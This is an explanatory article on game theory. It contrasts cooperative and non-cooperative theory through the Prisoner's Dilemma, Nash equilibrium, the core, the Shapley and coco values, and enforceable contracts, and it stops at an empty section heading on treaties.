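# Cooperative and non-cooperative game theory: cooperation and equilibrium play in social dilemmas

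## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the two meanings of "cooperative"

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 book, and since the early 1950s the field has had two branches. Cooperative theory deals with how players divide their joint gains when someone will enforce their agreements. Non-cooperative theory covers players who have no such enforcer, so their agreements last only as long as each of them finds it worthwhile to comply. The names are misleading because they refer to whether agreements are enforced, and players in either kind of model may work together or fight over the gains. A small game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, clears up much of this confusion.

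### The game and its only equilibrium

In a game, each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is a single action. Every combination of the players' strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that represents how much that player values the result, taking all of their motives into account.

In the usual story, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, are held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only win token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is called cooperating (with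 the other robber), and confessing is called defecting.

Each player's payoff is T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. A two-player game with these payoffs is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. The standard example has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
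|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best response in both cases, meaning the strategy that gives Row the highest payoff against Column's choice. One strategy strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating for Row. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column.

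Defecting remains Row's better choice even when Row is uncertain what Column will do. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting therefore yields 1 + q more, which is positive for every q and largest when Row is certain that Column will cooperate.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, supplied the general idea of a stable outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Checking the table against this takes four steps, two of them mirror images:

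- From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 5 by switching alone.
- Where only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by switching.
- From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium among the four cells. Nash also let players randomise over their strategies, and proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. Randomising adds no new equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma because, as Nash pointed out, no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, since a player who used one would do better by dropping it.

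The second of six small examples in Nash's paper is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, but Nash gave it no special attention. The game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research centre, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play a version of it 100 times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher saw the game as a counterexample to the claim that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, added the prisoners because he wanted a story for an audience of psychologists.

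In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players need to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is best, whatever the other player wants, knows or expects. In most games, they also have to consider what the other player will do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) includes an example in which two countries choose between war and peace. Mutual peace is worth 4 to each and mutual war 2, while a country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and leaves the neighbour with 0. The best response to peace is peace and the best response to war is war, so both mutual peace and mutual war are equilibria, and mistrust alone can bring about the worse one. Reassurance can help in this game, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is sure the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

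The game is a dilemma because both players do worse in equilibrium than they would if both cooperated. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one player better off and none worse off. Mutual cooperation is also the social optimum, the outcome with the highest sum of payoffs. The sum is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. The ordering T > R > P > S does not guarantee that mutual cooperation is the social optimum. If T were 7 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the sum would be 7 when only one player cooperated. Two players who tossed a coin to decide which of them would defect would then average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get by both cooperating. Some authors therefore add the condition that R be at least the average of T and S. The standard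 example meets it, since R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

A social dilemma is a situation, with any number of players, in which the choices that are best for each person individually leave everyone worse off than another set of available choices would. It need not involve crime. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one, and each must either keep their cap or give it away. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, then T is 4 (both caps), R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Barter is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever neither side can enforce the bargain.

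### Cooperative acts and cooperative games

An act is "cooperative" if it benefits the players jointly but leaves the one who does it worse off, which makes the everyday sense of the word a little more exact. In the standard example, if the other player cooperates, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. If the other player defects, it lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4. The pair's total payoff rises in both cases.

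When "cooperative" describes a game or a theory, it refers to enforcement. Nash drew the distinction in the 1951 paper. His own theory assumed the "absence of coalitions", with each participant acting "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". A cooperative game has the same kinds of players, strategies and payoffs, but the players may talk to one another and form coalitions, which are "enforced by an umpire". The term does not depend on whether anyone is generous or gives anything up.

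John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, drew the distinction slightly differently. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) records his view that players in a cooperative game can commit themselves fully to particular strategies, through enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, while players in a non-cooperative game cannot. Harsanyi dropped Nash's ban on communication as needlessly restrictive, arguing that talking doesn't really help players reach a cooperative outcome when nobody can enforce what they say.

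That reasoning is sound for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if Row promises to cooperate and Column believes it, the payoffs don't change, so each still does better by defecting. But the reasoning doesn't hold for every game. In the game of war and peace, two countries that could talk might well settle on peace, and once each expected it of the other, neither would have a reason to break the understanding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point about games of pure coordination, where players care only about matching each other's choice. Such games may be easy with communication and look difficult without it. This supports Harsanyi's definition, however. If talk can help players whose agreements can't be enforced, a theory of such players should allow for it, and enforcement is the better way to distinguish cooperative from non-cooperative games.

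Once the two senses of "cooperative" are distinguished, it is easy to find cooperation within non-cooperative theory, as in a price-fixing cartel. Cartel members usually cannot sue a partner who cheats, so they must have their own reasons to keep to the agreement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes identical firms that set prices in each period, with all customers going to the cheapest seller. If the firms met only once, competition would push the price down to cost. If they meet indefinitely, they can all charge the monopoly price until one of them undercuts the others, and charge cost from then on.

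Say the monopoly profit is 100 per period and there are two firms. Each earns 50 a period by going along. A cheat takes nearly 100 at once and nothing later. The cartel holds if the future stream of 50s is worth at least the extra 50 today, which it is when a firm values next period's money at half of today's or more. With ten firms each earns only 10, a cheat gains 90, and the required figure rises to nine tenths. The threat is credible as well, because once the price has fallen to cost, no firm can earn anything by raising its own. Every firm in this model is out for itself, and together they keep up an arrangement that serves them all. (It serves them at the expense of their customers, who are not players in the game. "Joint benefit" always means the benefit of the players.)

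Cooperative theory can also model very hard bargaining. In *Biform Games*, Brandenburger and Stuart (2004) consider a supplier who can supply only one of two firms, at a cost of $1. Customers will pay $9 for the first firm's product and $3 for the second's. Supplying the first firm creates the most value, $8. Brandenburger and Stuart analyze how this value is split using the core, which consists of the divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. The second firm gets nothing, but because it would bid up to $3 for the input, the supplier is sure of at least $2 after its cost. The supplier and the first firm bargain over the other $6.

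Now suppose the supplier spends $1 to put its brand on the second firm's product, so that customers will pay $7 for it. The first firm still gets the input, and the total value, before that dollar, is still $8. But the losing bidder can now go up to $7, which leaves only $2 to bargain over. If the supplier expects to get half of the amount in dispute, its profit rises from $5 to $6 after paying for the branding. The branding creates no value and only improves the supplier's bargaining position against the stronger firm. Few people would call that cooperative behaviour, but cooperative theory explains why it is profitable. Brandenburger and Stuart call the names of the two theories "perhaps unfortunate", and they quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that the core expresses "the idea of unbridled competition".

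### What goes into each theory and what comes out

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, also think the two names describe the difference badly. They prefer to say that non-cooperative theory starts from the possible actions of individual players, while cooperative theory starts from the possible joint actions of groups. Cooperative theory is therefore also called coalitional theory, which is a better name.

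| | Non-cooperative theory | Cooperative theory |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Each player's strategies, and the payoffs from every combination of them | The total payoff that each coalition can secure for its members |
| Output | Strategies from which no player gains by departing alone | One or more divisions of the total among the players |
| Input in the standard example | The four cells of the table | 1 for each player alone, 6 for the two together |
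| Output in the standard example | Mutual defection, with 1 for each | A way of sharing the 6 |

The last column assumes that the players can transfer payoff to each other, as they could with money. The figure of 1 is the payoff a player can guarantee by defecting.

Neither theory always gives a single answer. The game of war and peace has more than one equilibrium, and the core in the supplier's case is a range of divisions. Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory left the payoffs undetermined in most games other than two-person, zero-sum ones, and proposed extra postulates of rationality to determine them. Other theorists have accepted a range. The Shapley value, a rule that divides the gains according to what players add to coalitions, does give a single division.

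Coalition totals do not show how strongly a player is tempted to defect on a cooperator. The game of the two caps and the standard example have identical totals (1, 1 and 6), but T is 4 in the first and 5 in the second, so the temptation is twice as large in the standard example (2 against 1). Cooperative theory can ignore this difference because an umpire holds players to their agreements, so they cannot act on the temptation. Without an umpire, the size of T can matter a great deal.

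According to Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, non-cooperative models can show how the details of an interaction affect its result, but their predictions may be very sensitive to those details, which is a reason to want a theory that leaves them out. Nash hoped to connect the two theories by including the negotiations in a larger non-cooperative game, with every offer and reply as a move. This plan can suggest that non-cooperative theory is the more fundamental of the two, a ranking that Osborne and Rubinstein reject. The supplier example supports them, because Brandenburger and Stuart could work out what each party's position was worth without specifying who names a price first or who may walk away, as a non-cooperative model of the same deal would have required.

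## Cooperative theory: the core, the Shapley value and the division of joint gains

Suppose an umpire will hold the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma to whatever they agree. They will agree on the actions with the highest total payoff, and all they have left to settle is who gets how much of it. In the standard example the players are in identical positions and would presumably take 3 each. Sharing is harder when the positions differ, as in this lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma:

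| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 7 | 0, 9 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each player still does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is also the social optimum, with payoffs that sum to 10. Player 2 might claim 7 because that is player 2's payoff from mutual cooperation. Player 1 might answer that the total of 10 requires player 1's consent. Cooperative theory provides rules for weighing such claims, and these rules depend heavily on what each player could get without the other.

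### From a table of strategies to coalition totals

A coalition is any group of players who act together. A single player counts as a coalition, and so does the grand coalition, which contains everyone. The characteristic function v gives the total payoff v(S) that each coalition S can secure for its members. (S here means a set of players. It has nothing to do with the payoff S for cooperating with a defector.)

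These totals do not appear in the table, because what a player gets also depends on the other player. The cautious way to calculate them is to assume that everyone outside the coalition does whatever hurts it most. Player 1 might get 0 by cooperating but never gets less than 1 by defecting, so v(1) = 1. Player 2 can guarantee 3 by defecting, so v(2) = 3. Together they can get 10, so v(12) = 10.

A single number describes what a coalition can achieve only if its members can transfer payoff to one another without loss. Without such transfers, Serrano explains, a theorist has to list every combination of payoffs the members could reach.

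Side payments can make a large difference to the joint gains. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100 a day. They would earn $680 in total if the more profitable vendor had the beach to itself, but the other would then make only $80. With side payments, the vendor at the beach can compensate the one at the airport. Without them, a bargaining rule of Nash's has the two toss a coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average, $120 less in total than they could earn with side payments.

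### The core

A division is in the core if the payoffs x₁, x₂ and so on add up to the grand coalition's total and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S), so that no coalition can do better by leaving.

In the lopsided dilemma, this means that x₁ is at least 1, x₂ is at least 3 and the two sum to 10. Player 1 can therefore get anything from 1 to 7. The original payoffs of 3 and 7 are in the core, but so are 7 and 3. With only two players, the core excludes only divisions that one of them would reject.

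Larger groups have coalitions of intermediate size, and the core can then be very small or empty. Serrano's simplest example has three players who divide one unit by majority vote, so any two can take all of it. If they agree on a third each, two of them can leave and take a half each. The excluded player can then offer one of those two more than a half, and so on without end. No division is in the core, because every pair would have to get at least 1. Each player belongs to two pairs, so adding the three conditions shows that the players would need at least 1.5 between them, but they have only 1 to divide.

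Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley turned this calculation into a general test in the 1960s. In their test, each player divides their time among the coalitions they belong to, and each coalition S operates for a fraction w(S) of the time, with all of its members present. Each player's fractions must add up to 1. A game with transferable payoff has a non-empty core exactly when no such timetable produces a total, the sum of w(S)·v(S), greater than the grand coalition's. In the majority game, each pair can operate half the time, which produces 3 × ½ = 1.5, so the core is empty.

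### The Shapley value

Where the core leaves a range, or nothing at all, the Shapley value always picks out one division. Imagine that the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever they add to the total of those already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. For player i in a game with n players it is

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S that include i, of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

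where s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the other members of S are in the room when i arrives.

In the lopsided dilemma, player 1 adds 1 by arriving first and 10 − 3 = 7 by arriving second, for an average of 4. Player 2 adds 3 by arriving first and 10 − 1 = 9 by arriving second, for an average of 6. With two players, the Shapley value gives each what they could secure alone plus half of the remainder, which here is 1 + 3 for player 1 and 3 + 3 for player 2. To reach this division, both players cooperate, collecting 3 and 7, and player 2 then transfers one unit to player 1.

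Only the total of 10 from mutual cooperation matters for this result, not how it is initially split. If mutual cooperation had given 7 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, with v otherwise unchanged, the Shapley value would still be 4 and 6, and player 1 would transfer 3 units to player 2. The Shapley value is therefore consistent with player 1's position in the dispute above, that player 2 has no special claim to the gains from cooperation just because they initially go to player 2.

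Shapley arrived at the formula from four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the payoffs add up to the grand coalition's total.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- **Dummy player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** the solution to the sum of two games is the sum of their solutions.

No other rule satisfies all four. Symmetry and the dummy axiom are easy to defend as fair. Additivity is much harder to defend that way, and Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience with little ethical content. A later theorem by Peyton Young strengthens the case for the Shapley value. It replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on what that player adds to each coalition.

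Even so, a fair division need not be stable. In the earlier example of a supplier with two possible customers, the core leaves the weaker firm with nothing. The Shapley value, which averages over the six orders of arrival, gives it a third of a dollar, because it adds $2 when it arrives second, after the supplier. The supplier and the stronger firm then share about $7.67, but they could share $8 without the weaker firm.

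The Shapley value is defined even when the core is empty. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which one party has 35, five others have 13 each, and 51 votes carry a motion. The core is empty because, for any split of the prize, some winning coalition can do better for its members. If the six parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the large party turns it from losing to winning only when it joins third or fourth. Its Shapley value is therefore a third of the prize, and each small party's is 2/15. These shares look sensible as a measure of the power the seats confer, though the parties shouldn't be expected to settle on exactly this split.

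### The coco value

The Shapley value is calculated from the characteristic function, which discards most of the payoff table. In *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, Kalai and Kalai (2010) calculate a division directly from the table, which they call the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value. They split each cell into two parts. The common-interest part gives both players the average of their payoffs. The zero-sum part gives the player with the higher payoff half the difference between the two payoffs and takes the same amount from the other player. Adding the two parts gives back the original game.

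| Outcome of the lopsided dilemma | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 7 | 5, 5 | −2, 2 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 9 | 4.5, 4.5 | −4.5, 4.5 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

In the common-interest part, the players want the same thing, so they choose the cell with the highest payoff, 5 for each. In the zero-sum part, each tries to come out ahead of the other. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, and player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 1. Von Neumann showed in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value that each side can guarantee by playing well, choosing at random if necessary. The coco value is the sum of the results from the two parts, 5 − 1 = 4 for player 1 and 5 + 1 = 6 for player 2.

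The zero-sum part is used to measure how strong each player's position would be if talks broke down, and to set the side payment that corrects an equal split. The players do not actually play it. For the hot-dog vendors, the same method gives $440 and $240, so the vendor at the beach pays the one at the airport $160 a day.

It is no accident that the coco value and the Shapley value agree in the lopsided dilemma. For two players, player 1's payoff under each rule is half of the largest total plus a correction:

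- The Shapley correction is half of v(1) − v(2), the difference between what the two players can each guarantee.
- The coco correction is half of the largest difference between the two payoffs that player 1 can guarantee.

In any Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperating to defecting raises a player's own payoff and lowers the other's. Defecting is therefore the best way both to secure a good payoff and to get ahead of the other player. The two corrections are then equal and depend only on the payoffs from mutual defection.

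The rules can give different divisions when hurting the other player would greatly lower one's own payoff. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which only player 1 has a choice. In both, one action gives both players a payoff of 1. The other action leaves player 2 with 0 in both games, but gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in the first game and −100 in the second. Player 1 can guarantee 1 and player 2 can guarantee 0 in either game, so the Shapley value is 1.5 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2 in both. The coco value is the same as the Shapley value in the first game but 1 each in the second, because carrying out the threat no longer leaves player 1 better off than player 2. The coco value seems the better guide here, since few people would give up half a unit to avert a threat that would lower the threatener's own payoff by 101.

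The coco value is harder to defend when player 1 can either do nothing, which leaves both players with 0, or act, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 5. The coco value gives each player 3, but player 2 could refuse to talk, wait for player 1 to act out of self-interest, and collect 5. Kalai and Kalai reply with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. If either one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5, and the natural agreement is for one to water and the other to pay 2. If a neighbour whose sprinkler broke could claim the full 5, both would have a reason to wreck their own sprinklers. Kalai and Kalai also point out that player 1 could walk away first, leaving a gardener with orders to water only on receipt of $2.

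The sprinkler argument is a good reason for an arbitrator to use the rule. It corresponds to one of the axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value, that giving a player an extra action should never reduce that player's payoff. The rule is less well supported as a prediction of what player 2 will accept, since the gardener's orders matter only if player 1 cannot revoke them.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that for two players with transferable payoff, the coco value coincides with earlier solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, which take account of the threats players can make. Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, find that it is also closely related to their own max-perfect cooperative equilibrium, an outcome for which α, their measure of the degree of cooperation, is as high as possible.

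### A public goods game with three players

Most social dilemmas involve more than two people, so coalitions can include several players without including everyone. Suppose three players have endowments of 10, 10 and 20. Each decides how much to contribute to a common project and keeps the rest. Every unit contributed gives each player 0.6, whether or not that player contributed.

A player who contributes one unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, so contributing nothing is the best choice whatever the others do. In the only Nash equilibrium, the players keep their endowments and end with 10, 10 and 20, a total of 40. But each unit contributed produces 1.8 across the three players. If everyone contributes everything, each player receives 0.6 × 40 = 24, for a total of 72. All three are better off, but player 3 gains only 4, while the others gain 14 each.

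To calculate the coalition totals, suppose for the moment that outsiders contribute nothing. A single player keeps the endowment, so v(1) = v(2) = 10 and v(3) = 20. A pair gets back 1.2 for every unit its members contribute, so it contributes everything. This gives v(12) = 1.2 × 20 = 24 and v(13) = v(23) = 1.2 × 30 = 36. The grand coalition gets v(123) = 72.

The core is not empty. It includes the equal division, since every pair receives 48 and could get at most 36 by leaving. We find the Shapley value by having the players arrive in each of the six possible orders.

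| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 14 | 48 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 36 | 26 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 14 | 10 | 48 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| **Average** | **20⅓** | **20⅓** | **31⅓** |

After everyone has contributed in full and received 24, players 1 and 2 each pay 3⅔ to player 3. The gains over the Nash equilibrium are then 10⅓, 10⅓ and 11⅓, which is far more even than the 14, 14 and 4 without these payments. Player 3 gains slightly more because a pair that includes player 3 has more to invest. This division is also in the core.

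A version of the coco value exists for this game too. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) define a value for any number of players that takes threats into account and equals Kalai and Kalai's solution when there are two. For each coalition, they consider a contest between its members and everybody else, in which each side tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other side's. A player's value is the average result over the coalitions that include the player, with each coalition size weighted equally.

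In the public goods game, a pair that contributes a unit gains 0.2 but gives the outsider 0.6, so in a contest of this kind it contributes nothing. Player 3 alone has 20 against the others' 20, a difference of 0. Either pair that includes player 3 has 30 against 10, a difference of 20. All three players together face no opponent and get 72. The average of 0, 20 and 72 is 30⅔, which is player 3's value, and the same calculation gives players 1 and 2 a value of 20⅔ each. Each value equals the player's endowment plus a third of the gain of 32. In an earlier discussion paper with the same title, Kohlberg and Neyman stress that their value allows for the costs that "spoilers" impose on themselves. Here the spoilers are pairs who give up a small profit to deny the outsider a larger one, which lowers player 3's value by two thirds of a unit.

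### What a coalition expects of outsiders

The totals for the public goods game depend on the assumption that outsiders contribute nothing. If player 1 leaves and players 2 and 3 stay together, the pair still profits from contributing, so they put in all 30 of their units. Player 1 keeps the endowment of 10 and receives 0.6 × 30 = 18 from their contributions, ending with 28. Player 2 could also get 28 by leaving alone. Player 3 could keep 20 and receive 12 from the other two, ending with 32.

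If the players expect this, no division can satisfy them. The three claims add up to 28 + 28 + 32 = 88, and there is only 72 to share. The core is empty, although nobody's endowment, actions or payoffs have changed. (The three could never all collect on these claims, because each relies on the other two staying. The core has no requirement that claims be compatible. A division fails if even one player would gain by leaving.)

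Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, survey the assumptions that theorists have made about outsiders. The four main ones have Greek letters for names:

| Version of the core | How outsiders behave | v(1), v(2), v(3) in the public goods game | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | After the coalition has chosen, they reduce its payoff as far as they can | 10, 10, 20 | Not empty |
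| β | Before the coalition chooses, they do whatever will hold its payoff down most | 10, 10, 20 | Not empty |
| γ | Each acts alone, for their own benefit | 10, 10, 20 | Not empty |
| δ | They stay together and maximise their joint payoff | 28, 28, 32 | Empty |

The α, β and γ versions coincide in this game because contributing nothing is both the most harmful thing an outsider can do and the best choice for an outsider acting alone, but in general they differ. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, proves that a coalition's total is never higher under α than under β, and never higher under β than under γ. A coalition that moves last, as under β, can do at least as well as one that moves first. Under γ, the coalition also gives its best reply to what the outsiders do, but they are not trying to harm it. Higher totals give coalitions stronger claims, so the γ-core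 is never larger than the β-core, and the β-core is never larger than the α-core.

The gap can be large, as in a market where two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their combined output (and never below zero). A monopoly would produce 6 and earn 36. If the firms choose their outputs independently, each produces 4 and earns 16. Either firm could produce enough to drive the price to zero, so under α and β each is guaranteed only a profit of zero, and every division of the 36 is in the core. Under γ each firm can expect 16, so a division in the core must give each at least that much, and only the remaining 4 is open to bargaining.

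Chander reasonably objects that the α- and β-cores are often too large to be useful, because they allow for outsiders who harm the coalition even at their own expense, such as a firm that floods the market and ruins itself along with its rival. Under the γ-core, outsiders decline to help the coalition but don't try to harm it. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) takes the opposite view, that the β- and γ-cores have been studied much less than the α-core and are "arguably less natural and less well-motivated". The α-core has one clear merit, which is that it needs no theory of how outsiders think, because it rests on what a coalition can guarantee. But predicting what firms or governments will do all but requires such a theory, so Chander's argument is stronger for that purpose.

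The choice between γ and δ remains, and it determines the result in the public goods game. The γ assumption is awkward there because players 2 and 3 have no clear reason to disband once player 1 has left. They can get 36 by continuing to contribute together and only 30 by giving up.

Chander answers that the pair would do it to restart the negotiations. If full cooperation would give them 24 each, the pair gives up 36 for the prospect of 48. Player 1 can foresee this and so has nothing to gain by leaving. Chander models the talks as a game that repeats until some coalition forms, and shows that the grand coalition forms in equilibrium if the γ-core is not empty and the players share their gains accordingly. But the model assumes that players lose nothing by waiting, and Chander concedes that this is not true of real negotiations on climate or trade. If they lose much by waiting, the pair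 may well prefer the 36. Chander also discusses an example by Eric Maskin in which players can commit themselves to staying out, and one of them does so and free-rides on the other two.

Players may be uncertain how outsiders will group themselves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let a coalition assign probabilities to the possible groupings and use its expected payoff as its total. When mergers among outsiders benefit a coalition, as they do here, that total lies between the γ and δ figures.

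In the public goods game, suppose each player who considers leaving believes the other two will stay together with probability p. Players 1 and 2 can then each expect 10 + 18p alone, and player 3 can expect 20 + 12p. These amounts sum to 40 + 48p, which exceeds 72 once p is above two thirds. Pairs add no tighter limit, so the core is non-empty exactly when p is at most two thirds. The equal division is no longer in the core once p exceeds one third, because player 3 then expects more than 24 alone. The Shapley division calculated above stays in the core until p reaches about 0.57, beyond which players 1 and 2 expect more alone.

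Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reach a similar conclusion for games with identical players. They prove that the core of the three-player game is non-empty if a lone player thinks the other two are unlikely enough to merge. In larger games, the core is non-empty if coalitions give less and less weight to outsiders gathering in a few big groups. They defend these beliefs by arguing that large numbers of people find it hard to coordinate. Full cooperation is then stable partly because everyone doubts that the others could cooperate without them, which is a slightly uncomfortable result.

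### Full cooperation as a starting point

All of these divisions start from the total the players could reach by cooperating fully. Serrano states that the theory mostly takes as given that a coalition has formed and that certain payoffs are available to it, and covers only how its members will share them. The theory does not model how they come to take the actions needed to obtain those payoffs.

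In the lopsided dilemma the players would have to keep two promises. Both must cooperate, although each could gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, and player 2 must then give away 1 of its 7. In the public goods game player 3 gets 24 before any side payments when everyone contributes, but would get 32 by keeping the 20 while the others contributed. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge this problem for their own solution and list the need for binding agreements with side payments first among its limitations.

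The coalition totals at least show how much enforcement is worth to the players. The players in the lopsided dilemma earn 4 between them without an agreement and 10 with one, so they could give an umpire up to 6 and be no worse off. In the public goods game, the most they could give up is 32. Cooperative theory does not explain who would enforce the agreement or why the players would obey.

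## How agreements become enforceable

Nash proposed modelling negotiations as part of a larger non-cooperative game, an approach now called the Nash programme. This is one way to explain why players would obey an umpire. Signing or refusing to sign a contract becomes a move like any other, and game theorists can predict which moves self-interested players will make.

These models still require a court, or something that does a court's job, to hold signatories to what they signed. But the players choose whether to sign, so a theorist has to show why they would give up some of their freedom, and in some games they would not.

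### A contract for two players

Suppose the players in the standard example can each sign a contract before they choose their actions. If both sign, both must cooperate. If either refuses, the contract is void and both are free to do as they like, so a player who has signed will defect, as in the original game. Row's payoffs are then:

| | Column signs | Column refuses and cooperates | Column refuses and defects |
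|---|---|---|---|
| **Row signs** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Row refuses and cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Row refuses and defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Signing never gives Row less than refusing and defecting, and it gives 3 instead of 1 if Column signs. It also beats refusing and cooperating, whatever Column does. Signing is therefore weakly dominant. Column is in the same position, so both sign and both cooperate, in a game they play only once. The contract works because a player who refuses to sign also releases the other player, and so can't collect 5 from someone who signed.

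Signing is only weakly dominant. If Column refuses and defects, Row gets 1 with or without signing, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. It is fragile while signing is free. But if signing carried even a small fee, a player who expected the other to refuse would do better to refuse too.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same arrangement with a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant.

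Commitments that depend on what someone else does can easily be incompatible. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, "I will cooperate if you have signed this contract" always has a definite meaning.

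They prove that for any finite two-player game there is a set of such commitments whose equilibria cover every average payoff the players could reach together, provided that each gets at least what the other cannot stop them from getting. Nobody has to commit, since each player can still choose any original strategy without the other's commitment responding to it. (The name "folk theorem" comes from a similar result about repeated games.)

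In the standard example the guaranteed payoff is 1, so an equilibrium can give each player 3, but it can also give each of them 1, or give Row 4⅓ and Column 1. Under the contract that produces the last result, both players cooperate a third of the time, and Row defects while Column cooperates the rest of the time.

The players can run this lottery without an umpire. Each attaches a secret number between 0 and 1 to the contract, and the fractional part of the sum decides which cell they play. If one player picks a number at random, every fractional part is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the result. If they submit different contracts, each plays a fallback strategy that limits the other's payoff, which here means defecting. Moshe Tennenholtz had earlier studied players who submit computer programs that can read each other, but his result covered only part of this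 range of payoffs.

So enforceable contracts make cooperation possible in every such game, but they leave other outcomes possible too. Kalai and colleagues picture a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many contracts on the shelf. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, and without talking first they probably won't. Conditional commitments also don't always serve the public. For example, shops may promise to match any competitor's price, and in some markets such promises make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

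### Treaties that some players can stay out of

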